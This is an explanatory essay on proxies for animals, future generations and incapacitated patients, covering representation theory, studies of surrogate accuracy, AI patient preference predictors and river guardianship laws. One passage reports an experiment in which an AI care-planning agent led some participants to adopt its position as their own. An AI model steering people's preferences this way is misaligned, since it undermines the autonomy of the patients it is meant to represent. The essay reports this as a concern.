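# Proxies for beings that cannot speak: animals, future people and others in collective decisions

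## What it means to represent a being that cannot speak

In political representation, some people act on behalf of others in public decisions. In democracies it rests mostly on elections, in which citizens choose a legislator, tell that legislator what they want, and vote again a few years later. Animals, people not yet born and people who have lost the capacity to decide can do little or none of this, although laws and public works affect them too. Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed, and in some places created, stand-ins for them, including legal guardians, public commissioners, lawyers for animals and reserved seats in parliament. A voiceless being here means one that is affected by a decision but cannot state a view in the process of making it. A proxy is a person, office or machine that takes part in the decision in that being's place.

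Suppose a regional government has to decide whether to license a dam whose reservoir would flood a valley. Voters in the region can write to their representatives, speak at the hearing, go to court, and turn the government out at the next election. A woman with advanced dementia, whose care home stands in the valley, may still be on the electoral roll and has a daughter who can speak for her. The salmon that spawn upriver have at most a chapter in an environmental assessment, perhaps written by a consultant the builder pays. The people who will live beside the river in a hundred years, with cheap electricity or with a reservoir full of silt, have nobody to speak for them. Only the voters have a say of their own, and the rest depend on whether some voter or official happens to care about them.

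### Making the absent present

Most theorists of representation still begin with Hanna Pitkin, an American political theorist who analysed the word's ordinary uses in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). On Pitkin's definition, to represent is to "make present again" someone who is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin saw a paradox here. The representative must really act, and so needs some independence, yet the represented must in some sense act through the representative.

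That requirement separates a representative from a guardian, who has the legal power and duty to act for a particular being. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey (2019), in *Enfranchising the future*, describe the difference as one of attribution. People say that Americans made a law when Congress passes it, but nobody says that a child decided to sell a house when the child's guardian sells it.

Pitkin thought that the represented need not have a view on every question, as long as they could form one and the representative would then have to take it into account. Their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". A voter who has never thought about dams passes this test easily, and the woman with dementia once did. People born next century will have wishes, but too late to affect the licence, and a salmon has wants but cannot form an opinion on hydroelectricity. On Pitkin's strict terms,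 much of what a proxy does for these beings is therefore closer to guardianship than to representation. This matters mainly because the proxy alone is responsible for any errors, since the being never had a chance to object.

### Delegates and trustees

A delegate follows the instructions of the people they represent, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what is good for those people. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, after a fellow politician had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. Burke granted that a member should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always put their interest before his own. But he refused to give up his judgement to them, saying that a representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He saw lawmaking as a matter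 of reason, so he thought it made no sense for one group to hear the arguments when another, perhaps three hundred miles away, had already decided the answer.

Every proxy for a voiceless being is at least partly a trustee, who uses their own judgment, because the being gives no instructions for a delegate to follow. The woman with dementia comes closest to giving them, since she may have written some down while she could. But her letter is ten years old and about medical treatment, so her daughter has to work out what it implies about a dam. Anyone who treats the salmon's behaviour as an instruction has to interpret even more.

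A proxy for beings that cannot speak is an unusual kind of trustee. Burke thought a member of parliament owed loyalty to the whole nation and should resist his own constituents when their interest clashed with the general good. A proxy for salmon who followed this rule might well accept a dam that harms them because the nation needs the electricity. The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld has argued that the old distinction between trustees and delegates combines three separate matters: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far the representative responds to the threat of sanctions. A proxy for salmon aims at the good of a part, relies on the proxy's own judgement, and faces no sanctions from the salmon, whereas Burke's voters could argue with him and choose someone else at the next election.

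Pitkin reads Burke as holding an idea that any proxy for beings that cannot speak needs, which is that interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If that is right, a competent person can discover what is good for salmon, or for the people of the next century, without asking them.

### Why the electoral account fails

The standard account of representation has two parts. Authorisation is the act or rule that gives a representative the right to act for someone, and accountability is the means by which others can question, correct or remove that representative. In an election, the same voters who authorise a legislator can later judge the results, so a legislator who expects to face them again has a reason to consider their wishes.

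As Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out, people not yet born cannot appoint a representative or complain if one misrepresents them. This would matter less if others could foresee their interests accurately and judge the representative's work by them, but the further ahead one looks, the less one knows about those interests. Animals' interests are easier to know because animals exist now, but animals cannot appoint or dismiss a representative either. A politician who dislikes a dam for private reasons can exploit this by claiming that future generations dislike it, since none of their members can contradict the claim.

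The American political theorist Jane Mansbridge offers a partial solution by distinguishing between controlling representatives through sanctions and selecting them well in the first place. If a representative already wants what the represented want, close monitoring matters less, and the representative can be held accountable by explaining their decisions. A river biologist who has spent a career restoring salmon runs fits this description. But Mansbridge designed her model for voters, who can assess candidates and question them. Salmon can't do this, so someone else has to judge whether the biologist's aims match theirs, and that person needs checking too.

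### Representatives whom nobody elected

Rehfeld's general theory of representation (2006) does not require the represented to approve of their representative. On this view, someone is a representative when a relevant audience accepts that person as standing in for a group in order to perform some function. The audience decides whom to accept by rules under which a selection agent uses a decision rule to choose from a qualified set. In the dam case, the audience is the licensing board, which wants somebody to speak for the salmon at its hearing. The environment minister (the selection agent) might have to appoint whichever candidate a scientific panel ranks highest (the decision rule) from among fisheries biologists with no ties to the builder (the qualified set). If the board accepts the outcome, the biologist represents the salmon. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of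 Future Generations*, applies the same terms to Israel's former commissioner for future generations, whom the Speaker of parliament appointed from a pool that excluded recently active politicians.

Courts sometimes act as audiences of this kind. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children, through their parents, sue over timber licences on behalf of both themselves and unborn generations, even though nobody in those generations had asked them to.

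Rehfeld's theory explains how such a person comes to count as a representative, but it does not guarantee that the person is a good one. He lets the audience use any rule it thinks fit. For instance, other governments may recognise whoever controls a country's army as speaking for that country. The political theorist Anja Karnein objects that the rule must respect some norms about how the representative relates to the represented. Courts do seem to look for such a link. In 2015, a Dutch court hearing the Urgenda Foundation's climate case noted that the foundation's statutes committed it to a more sustainable society.

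In *The Representative Claim* (2006), the British political theorist Michael Saward breaks the act of claiming to represent someone into five elements: a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which is related to a referent, before an audience. A conservation charity (the maker) might tell a licensing board (the audience) that its chief scientist (the subject) stands for the salmon's need to reach their spawning grounds (the object). The referent is the fish in the river. The important distinction is between object and referent, because the object is only a portrait of the fish. Saward compares such a portrait to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is not Rembrandt himself. An angling club could offer the same board a different portrait, in which the salmon need a hatchery and the river's dam is harmless. Saward criticises both sides of the debate between delegates and trustees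 for assuming that the interests of the represented are simply there to be known.

Human constituents can dispute how they are portrayed, or in Saward's phrase "read back" the claim, by asking what entitles someone else to say what they want. In *Making Representations*, Saward adds that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Saward's list of representative claims includes the claim to know what animals want. Rival scientists and anglers can contest the charity's portrait of the salmon, but the salmon can neither accept nor reject it. Saward also warns that claims can silence the people they describe by taking over their voice and making their absence look natural, and a being that cannot speak has no later chance to take its voice back.

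Rose concludes that because nobody can consult people not yet born, a proxy can represent only their construed interests, meaning the interests that the proxy ascribes to them. Rose compares this with the use of "proxy" in statistics, for a variable that researchers can measure in place of one that they cannot. A statistician can sometimes test a stand-in on cases where the true quantity is available, and trust it elsewhere on that basis, but no such cases exist yet for people of the next century, which should worry anyone acting as their political proxy.

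### The all-affected principle

Rehfeld and Saward explain how somebody could come to speak for the salmon. The usual argument that the board should hear from the salmon at all is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have their interests counted in making it. The principle has a precedent in Justinian's code of Roman law, which required that what touches all alike be approved by all. As Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle*, the modern version comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. He went beyond counting interests and proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available.

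The main objection is that the principle sets no limit on the electorate, as Dahl himself recognized. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them. The dam also affects people far away, since its electricity changes prices across the border and its cement adds to global warming. Nobody knows before the vote which option will win, so a cautious list of voters has to include everyone whom any option might affect. The political philosopher Robert Goodin wrote in 2007 that the principle seems to give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided everywhere". If animals and all later generations are included, most of the electorate would be unable to vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends Goodin's expansive reading as the only coherent one, but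 concludes that the principle then cannot settle who belongs to the group that decides, which was its original purpose.

A tighter rule, the all-subjected principle, would give the vote only to those subject to the law. It keeps the electorate finite but offers little to salmon, and on a narrow legal reading today's policies affect future people without binding them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and conclude that the all-affected principle has to supplement it anyway.

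A better reply is that inclusion need not mean a vote. The political philosopher Pablo Magaña, who defends applying the principle to animals, notes that some versions require only that institutions represent the interests of those affected. A licensing board can do that for the salmon. The boundary problem then narrows to the question of which interests matter enough to count, and Magaña concedes that nobody can answer it without taking a moral position. His own argument rests on mammals' interest in avoiding pain and suffering, so extending it to salmon would require a further argument.

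The dam will change who moves to the district and who has children with whom, so many of the particular people living there in a century would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the dam made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, after Derek Parfit's work, and many of them resist the conclusion. A proxy can partly avoid the problem by speaking for whoever will live there, without assuming that they would be the same people under both plans.

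Whether participation is the right goal is also open to doubt. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration in the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, holds that the most important questions are about what the decisions should be, and only secondarily about who takes part in them. A statute against damming spawning rivers might protect salmon better than any spokesman. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey show why the purpose of representing future people matters. If the purpose is justice towards them, a proxy is one tool among several, and a legislature may replace it with a better one. If the purpose is democratic legitimacy, those affected must be represented whether or not this improves the outcome. For animals, the argument from justice seems much stronger, since representation at a hearing benefits a salmon only through its effect on the decision.

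### Fidelity to wishes and fidelity to interests

Fidelity is how closely a proxy's choices match what the represented being wants or what is good for it, which can differ. A trout that takes a baited hook is doing what it wants, but the hook harms it. When a proxy decides for a patient, substituted judgement means choosing as the patient would have chosen, and the best-interests standard means choosing what is good for the patient, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise.

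Evidence about wishes comes from what a being has said or done. The woman in the care home stated opinions for most of her life, and her daughter remembers some of them. If the staff take her to look at another home, she may show by her manner whether she likes it. For salmon there is only behaviour. Magaña notes that some theorists think animals can express preferences to humans to some degree. A biologist could open two channels and see which one the fish take, but this would not show what they would choose if they understood the whole plan, and it is not clear that there is an answer to that question. People born next century have left no evidence of their wishes, and a proxy who claims to know those wishes is extrapolating from people alive now.

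Interests are easier to study, because the evidence need not come from the being itself. Biologists can count how many salmon reach the spawning grounds and how many die in the turbines. Even then, the proxy must decide whether to speak for each fish or for the survival of the run, which a hatchery might secure at the expense of the wild fish. For future people, theorists have proposed a short list of interests anyone would have, such as bodily needs, basic rights and the freedom to direct one's own life. Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, started by assuming that people five hundred years from now will be very much like us, and if so the list is fairly safe. But the list is thin, since knowing that everyone needs clean water does not settle whether the valley is worth more as farmland or as a reservoir. Karnein finds a further difficulty with including freedom,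 because respecting people's freedom usually means deferring to the preferences they turn out to have. Future people will also disagree with one another. A dam may provide power to people alive in forty years but leave silt for those alive in two hundred, so a proxy who is faithful to one generation fails the other.

One question for any proxy is how anyone would notice an error. Researchers can compare a daughter's guesses about a patient's wishes with what other patients say while they still can, and a biologist's forecast with next year's count of fish. Future people will eventually be able to judge those who spoke for them, but only long after those proxies have left office.

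The other question is who appoints, checks and removes the proxy. Ahlhaus, in *Representing animals in political processes*, distinguishes representatives authorised by third parties, such as animal welfare officers, from activists and organisations that authorise themselves. Nobody in government appoints the activists or can dismiss them when they misrepresent the animals. Courts, auditors and a parliament can check an official proxy, but they all answer to people with interests of their own. In the dam case, the government that wants the electricity would choose the salmon's proxy, set the budget and decide whether to fill the post again.

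## How accurately relatives decide for patients

Researchers can best measure how accurately a proxy decides in medicine, because they can ask people what they would want while those people can still answer. Hospitals also need proxies often. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults could not make their own decisions when a key medical choice had to be made. Someone else, usually a spouse or an adult child, then decides for them. Doctors call this person a surrogate.

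### The order of standards

Medical ethics and the law in many countries rank the grounds on which a surrogate may decide for a patient. The patient's own earlier instructions come first, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept or refuse if they lost the ability to decide. Without such instructions, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, inferring what the patient would have chosen from their values, past choices and remarks. If the patient was never able to decide, or left no evidence of what they would have wanted, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard, which usually means choosing what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances.

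This order varies by country. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors. Other decisions must be in the patient's best interests, and the decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes when judging what those interests are.

Suppose the woman with dementia in the valley care home develops pneumonia. In the letter she wrote ten years ago, she refused a breathing machine but did not mention antibiotics, so her daughter has to use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides that standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to follow the answer. Experiments can test only how well surrogates answer the counterfactual question.

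Patients can choose their surrogate in advance. If they haven't, most US states rank their relatives in a fixed order, and a court can appoint a guardian. Michigan Medicine's *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* describes patients with court-appointed guardians as highly vulnerable, especially those with professional guardians.

### Asking patients and surrogates separately

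David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled the existing tests in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In these tests, researchers described a situation in which the patient could no longer decide, and asked the patient which treatments they would want. They separately described the same situation to the surrogate and asked them to predict the patient's answer. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, with little hope of waking after several months, and the question was whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stopped.

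The review covered 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers about 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had already discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not.

Relatives' accuracy can be compared with that of a stranger who always gives the most common answer, which is a more demanding test than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had taken part in the same survey. One question asked whether they would forgo life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them unable to decide and doctors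 thought recovery unlikely. Some 94.6% would forgo them, and 81.3% correctly identified their partner's answer. Most of the others said they had no idea, and only 8.4% were wrong. A stranger who assumed that everybody would forgo treatment would still have scored higher than the partners did.

The partners did worst where people's wishes differ most. Nearly 42% were wrong about whether it mattered to their partner to choose where to die, but only 7.5% were wrong about the importance of living without pain. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, which left them little reason to ask. Those who felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well did get about half a question more right, out of three, than those who felt they did not, but they still made many mistakes.

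Results for dementia vary more. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles, most of them on how well surrogates predict. Agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, which is close to the 2006 figure. Both extremes come from one study of 14 pairs. Surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia all predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had heard only a description. The sample is far too small to rely on, but the result suggests that some errors arise because patient and surrogate picture the illness differently.

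Clayton and colleagues also report mixed evidence on whether talking improves surrogates' predictions. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of a correct prediction if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. Ten years later, a study of 2,750 pairs found that discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure, but no less likely to be wrong. Families that talk in detail probably differ from other families in other ways too, so the 1998 result does not show that the talking itself improved the predictions.

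### Projection and caution

Surrogates often project, mistaking their own wishes for the patient's. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. A study described in *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) found that surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seem to influence whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment.

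Projection is a reasonable first guess because people who share a culture and a household often agree. It fails for patients with unusual wishes, who also have the most to gain from a proxy who knows them well. If the woman in the care home would want every possible treatment for religious reasons her daughter doesn't share, the daughter will decide wrongly whether she projects her own views or follows a rule based on what most people want.

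A surrogate can also correctly predict what the patient would want and then choose something else, and better information about the patient's wishes would not correct this. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (2019), by the same three researchers, summarises experiments in which people expected others to take about the same risks as themselves, yet chose more cautiously for others than for themselves. In medicine, the cautious choice is usually the option most likely to keep the patient alive. The daughter might believe that her mother would refuse a treatment, but still agree to it because she does not want to be the person who let her die.

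Such errors are hard for anyone else to notice. The patient's doctor is well placed to challenge a surrogate, but several studies found that doctors predict patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives do.

### Predicting wishes from data

If knowing the patient adds so little, a statistical rule might predict their wishes as well as a relative does. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule that used no information about the individual in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios didn't state these odds, so the researchers went by whether the prognosis sounded hopeful. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were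 right in 78.4% on the same scenarios. Both scores are higher than the overall 68% for surrogates, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers had to leave out.

In 2014 Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid turned the idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to link treatment wishes to traits such as age, education and religion. Clinicians could use its output as information for a discussion, as a default that the surrogate may reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override.

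Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025) using data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a European survey. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in health records, and a third on more detailed personal preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest better than the person's partner did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The gain is modest. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so predicting yes for everyone would be right nearly two thirds of the time.

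Other researchers want to train a language model on the patient's own words. Brian Earp and colleagues call such a model a personalised patient preference predictor. It would learn from sources such as emails, social media posts and health records, and perhaps from answers to hypothetical cases. Relatives or doctors could then ask it what the patient would want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a model personalised with interviews that predicted people's general attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Earp and colleagues had not yet formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

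NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, which learns from sessions in which a person works through medical scenarios. This figure is hard to compare with 70.6% because the system shows people the reasons for its suggestions, which may persuade some of them to agree. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes this effect in an experiment on care planning with an AI agent. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then came to agree with it. One of the researchers warned that people may mistake a position that came from the model for their own.

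All these scores, for both relatives and machines, measure agreement with what people said they would want in an imagined illness, and those answers change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their stated preferences unpredictably. No one can check a prediction about a patient who has actually lost capacity. As Earp and colleagues point out, the patient may die without regaining it, and one who recovers may no longer think as they did before the illness.

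### A correct prediction is not consent

One objection to predictors is that even a perfect prediction lacks the authority of a patient's own decision. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that writing an advance directive is an act of will, much like consenting to an operation, as well as evidence of what the patient wants. Funer and Hempeler apply this argument to predictors and conclude that hospitals respect autonomy better by helping people record their wishes than by guessing those wishes more accurately.

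Starke, who helped build the Swiss predictor, and his colleague Ralf Jox have argued that respect for autonomy also requires understanding a patient's reasons, which they think takes a relationship with the person. Earp and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether a language model could understand reasons in the relevant sense, and that some preferences may not come from reasoning. They accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying someone's preferences.

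The objection is a strong reason to prefer an advance directive wherever one exists, but a much weaker reason to prefer relatives to machines, because a daughter's guess is not her mother's consent either. For people who can still decide, one suggestion is that a predictor could draft a directive for them to correct and approve. Their approval would avoid the problem by turning the prediction into an instruction, but there would still be a danger that the opinions in it came from the machine.

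In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors of patients' preferences, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

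### From substitute to supported decisions

Disability law has moved away from the question of how well one person can decide for another and towards helping disabled people make their own decisions. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. States must also provide the support that disabled people may need to exercise it.

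Under supported decision-making, the disabled person still makes the decision. A supporter might explain a lease in simple words, go with the person to see the flat, or tell the landlord what a particular gesture means. The approach relies on dependent agency, the ability to pursue one's own good with the help of trusted others. But a supporter who interprets gestures can project their own views onto the person as easily as a surrogate can. Article 12 therefore calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, including regular review by an independent authority or a court.

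The UN committee that monitors the convention went further in its General Comment No. 1 of 2014, telling states to replace substitute decision-making altogether, even when significant efforts fail to establish a person's wishes. In those cases, decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than best interests. A supporter would look at how the person has lived, what they have enjoyed or resisted, and what those close to them remember.

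This works for the woman with dementia, whose life contains plenty to interpret. Critics doubt that it can work for someone who has been unresponsive since birth, or for an unconscious stranger whom nobody can identify. There is little or no will to interpret in such cases, so whoever decides is making a substitute decision, even if it is called something else. Several governments have kept an exception. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow substitute decisions as a last resort. Peru abolished guardianship for most disabled adults in 2018, but kept it for people in a coma who had not named a supporter beforehand.

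The committee's defenders can reply that the label affects behaviour, since a supporter who has to justify an interpretation will look harder for signs of what the person wants. That is a good argument for trying interpretation first, but if the search finds nothing, an honest proxy would have to admit to deciding by the person's best interests.

### Patients who never had a view

American courts faced this problem long before the convention. In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts considered the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had had a profound intellectual disability all his life. The court applied substituted judgement anyway. It asked what he would choose if he were competent, while taking into account that he could not understand his treatment. It approved withholding chemotherapy, although it accepted that most people with his illness would choose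 to have it.

New York's highest court rejected this kind of reasoning in 1981. John Storar had terminal cancer and the understanding of a small child, and his mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. The court thought it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were competent, and repeated an expert's comparison with asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. It ruled that the transfusions should have continued. The court seems right that the question was unrealistic, since a competent Storar would have been a different man with a different history, and nothing about the real Storar could show what that man would want.

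Nobody can check a proxy's guesses about what salmon or people not yet born would want, because they have left no earlier wishes or answers to compare the guesses with. Preference predictors don't solve this problem, because they depend on surveys of similar individuals who can speak. Proxies for salmon or future people probably also project their own wishes, as relatives do. Husbands and wives misjudge each other after decades together, and these proxies have less evidence to correct them.

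The 68% figure does not apply directly to such proxies, because questions about resuscitation are unusually personal. The Swiss couples rarely misjudged how much their partners cared about living without pain, but far more often misjudged their preferences about where to die and whether to have company. A proxy for animals may likewise be fairly reliable about severe pain, of which behaviour and physiology also provide evidence, but much less reliable about how an animal would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

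## Guardians for the Whanganui and Ganges rivers

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Christopher Stone proposed that American courts appoint guardians for rivers and forests, as they already did for people who could no longer manage their own affairs. Legislators and judges in several countries have since tried versions of his idea.

### Stone's argument

Stone, a law professor in California, began with how the common law treated a polluted stream. Only a downstream landowner could sue the polluter, the court weighed only that landowner's losses, and any damages went to the landowner. Stone imagined a polluter who does $10,000 of harm a year to a stream but only $3,000 of harm to the people who sue. If cleaning up would cost more than $3,000, the polluter can pay them and keep polluting, and nobody has to spend the money on restocking the fish.

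He wanted the stream itself to hold rights, meaning that someone could sue in its name, the court would count the harm to the stream, and the remedy would benefit it. He thought streams could have rights even though they cannot speak, because companies, universities and infants cannot speak either and lawyers speak for them. Rights would not make a forest untouchable, he noted, since the state could still execute human beings even though they had rights.

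Under his scheme, a "friend" of a natural object, such as an environmental group, would apply to a court to become its guardian. The guardian could inspect the land, monitor pollution, sue, and appear at hearings on matters such as water standards. A court could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest.

Stone expected critics to object that no guardian could know what a river needs. He replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water, because the grass turned yellow and no longer sprang back underfoot, and that he could be more certain of this than the Attorney General could be about whether the United States wanted to appeal a ruling. Likewise, he argued, the guardian of pines threatened by smog could be surer that the pines wanted the smog to stop than company directors could be that "the corporation" wanted to pay a dividend.

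The reply works well for obvious damage, such as poisoned water or dying trees. It is weaker when the choice is between two living states of the same place. Yellow grass shows that a lawn will die without water, but a gardener who lets it die may get a dry meadow full of insects, and the grass does not show which would be better for the ground. Stone partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that the more encompassing the entity, the less certain anyone can be about what it wants. A whole river, with its fish and wetlands, is a much harder case than a lawn.

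Stone wanted a guardian from outside government, for the same reason that a citizen wants an independent lawyer. Critics might say that government departments already looked after nature, but Stone answered that the Department of the Interior had several goals and many interest groups to satisfy. He also quoted a newspaper's complaint that water users held five of the seven seats on California's regional water quality boards.

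He was less sure who should supervise the guardian, since a river has no human beneficiaries with a personal reason to do it. He suggested the Attorney General, who also supervises charities. But elsewhere in the article he describes attorneys general as political officials with too many other concerns to protect nature reliably.

The US Supreme Court did not adopt the idea in 1972, when it ruled against the Sierra Club in a case about a ski resort, although Justice William Douglas endorsed it in a dissent. The idea had more success in other countries. *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene* (2023) revisits Stone's work in light of the global movement for the rights of nature that had developed by then.

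### Te Awa Tupua

The best-developed guardianship, in New Zealand, began as a remedy for a wrong done to people. The Māori of the Whanganui River held rights to it under tikanga, their customary law. They still held these rights in May 1840, when 14 of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown (Kelly, 2020). The Crown then took control of the river. The explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists the grievances that followed, including the removal of minerals and the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectricity. The Crown and the Whanganui iwi (tribes) signed a settlement in 2014, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017) put it into law.

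The Act recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, an "indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, and makes it a legal person. This whole includes the tributaries, connected lakes and wetlands, and the beds beneath them. A legal person can own property, sue and owe debts, but someone has to act for the river. The Act gives that job to an office called Te Pou Tupua, which it describes as the river's "human face".

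Two people hold the office together. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other for the Crown. Each side must tell the other whom it has in mind and invite comments before they jointly appoint both people for three years. In August 2017 the iwi and the Crown appointed the first pair, Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister, and Turama Hawira, a tribal historian, as Scoop's *Historic Inauguration Ceremony Welcomes Te Pou Tupua* (2017) reported. Although each side nominates one person, the Whanganui Chronicle described the office as a single role that represents neither the Crown nor iwi.

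The guardians must act in the river's interests, promote its health and well-being, and uphold four values that the Act sets out in Māori and English:

- The river is the source of spiritual and physical sustenance, for the life in it and for the communities along it.
- It flows as one whole from the mountains to the sea.
- "I am the River and the River is me", which expresses the inalienable connection of the iwi and hapū (kin groups within an iwi) with the river and their responsibility for its health.
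- The small and large streams form one river, whose many communities work together for its well-being.

These values give the guardians more guidance than Stone's lawn does, but they can still be interpreted in many ways. Parliament defined "health and well-being" to include economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being. A guardian who accepted a new wharf because it brought jobs to the river's towns could therefore claim to be complying with the Act.

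Two other bodies work alongside the office. Te Karewao, an advisory group, normally has three members: one from the trust that represents the Whanganui iwi, one from the other iwi and one from local councils. Te Kōpuka, a strategy group of up to 17, writes a plan for the river. Its members come from iwi, councils, the conservation department, tourism, farming and other interests. Genesis Energy, which runs the hydroelectric scheme on the headwaters, has one seat. The group tries to reach consensus but, if it fails, can decide by a 75% majority, so no single member can block its plan.

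The Crown also paid NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health. The guardians make the final decisions on grants after taking advice from Te Karewao, but they must award the Crown's contribution through a competitive process. They can cover their office's costs from the income on that contribution and from other donations, so they depend less on the annual budget than many public watchdogs do.

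### What the guardians can and cannot stop

Although the river is a legal person, its guardians have limited power over the water. The Act transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, and nobody may sell them while they remain part of the bed. But the river does not own its water or fish. Nobody needs the guardians' consent to take, dam or divert the water, or to discharge waste into it. Existing permits and private property rights continue, including the rights of state-owned companies. The settlement therefore did not end the diversion of the headwaters, which was one of the grievances that led to it.

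If the dam in the imaginary valley were planned for the Whanganui, the guardians could not veto the use of the water. They might be able to refuse the use of the riverbed under the dam wall, since under the Act this may require their consent. But the government could still use its public works powers to take a limited interest in the land, such as an easement, after involving the guardians in drawing up the proposal.

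The guardians' influence comes mainly from the duties of other officials. A council that writes a regional plan must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values. When it decides on a permit, it need only "have particular regard to" them. In both cases it keeps its discretion but must explain in writing how it met the duty. The guardians can also take part in hearings and help agree on a register of people qualified to decide permit applications that affect the river.

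Under New Zealand's planning law, when an affected person consents to a project in writing, the authority normally disregards the project's effects on that person. Parliament made an exception for the Whanganui, so the authority must still consider any harm to the river even if its guardians consent. This helps protect the river if the guardians agree to something they should have refused. Few arrangements for proxies allow for the proxy being wrong, and it would make sense to copy this exception elsewhere.

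The guardians report every year to the minister and the chair of the iwi trust, and the minister presents the report to parliament. The Auditor-General audits their accounts. The iwi and the Crown can remove a guardian only if they agree, so a minister cannot act alone to dismiss a guardian over, for example, their stand on a power station. Since 2022, guardians whose terms have expired stay on until they are reappointed or replaced. A minister could still decline to reappoint a guardian, but would need the iwi's agreement to appoint a replacement.

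### Dredging the port

Te Pūwaha, the NZ$87 million redevelopment of the port at the river's mouth, is a small test of the framework because it was the first major infrastructure project to recognise Te Awa Tupua. Ellis (2024), in *Whanganui Port seeks long-term consent to dredge basin*, described a plan to dredge the basin and release the spoil into the river's main channel on outgoing flows. By September 2025 silt was about to make the basin unusable, and the regional council approved emergency dredging but banned dumping in the river. Ellis (2025), in *Dredging green-lit to save Whanganui Port project*, reported that contractors also had to contain stirred-up sediment behind silt curtains, partly to protect whitebait, which are young native fish. Representatives of the hapū could stop the work at once if anyone breached the conditions.

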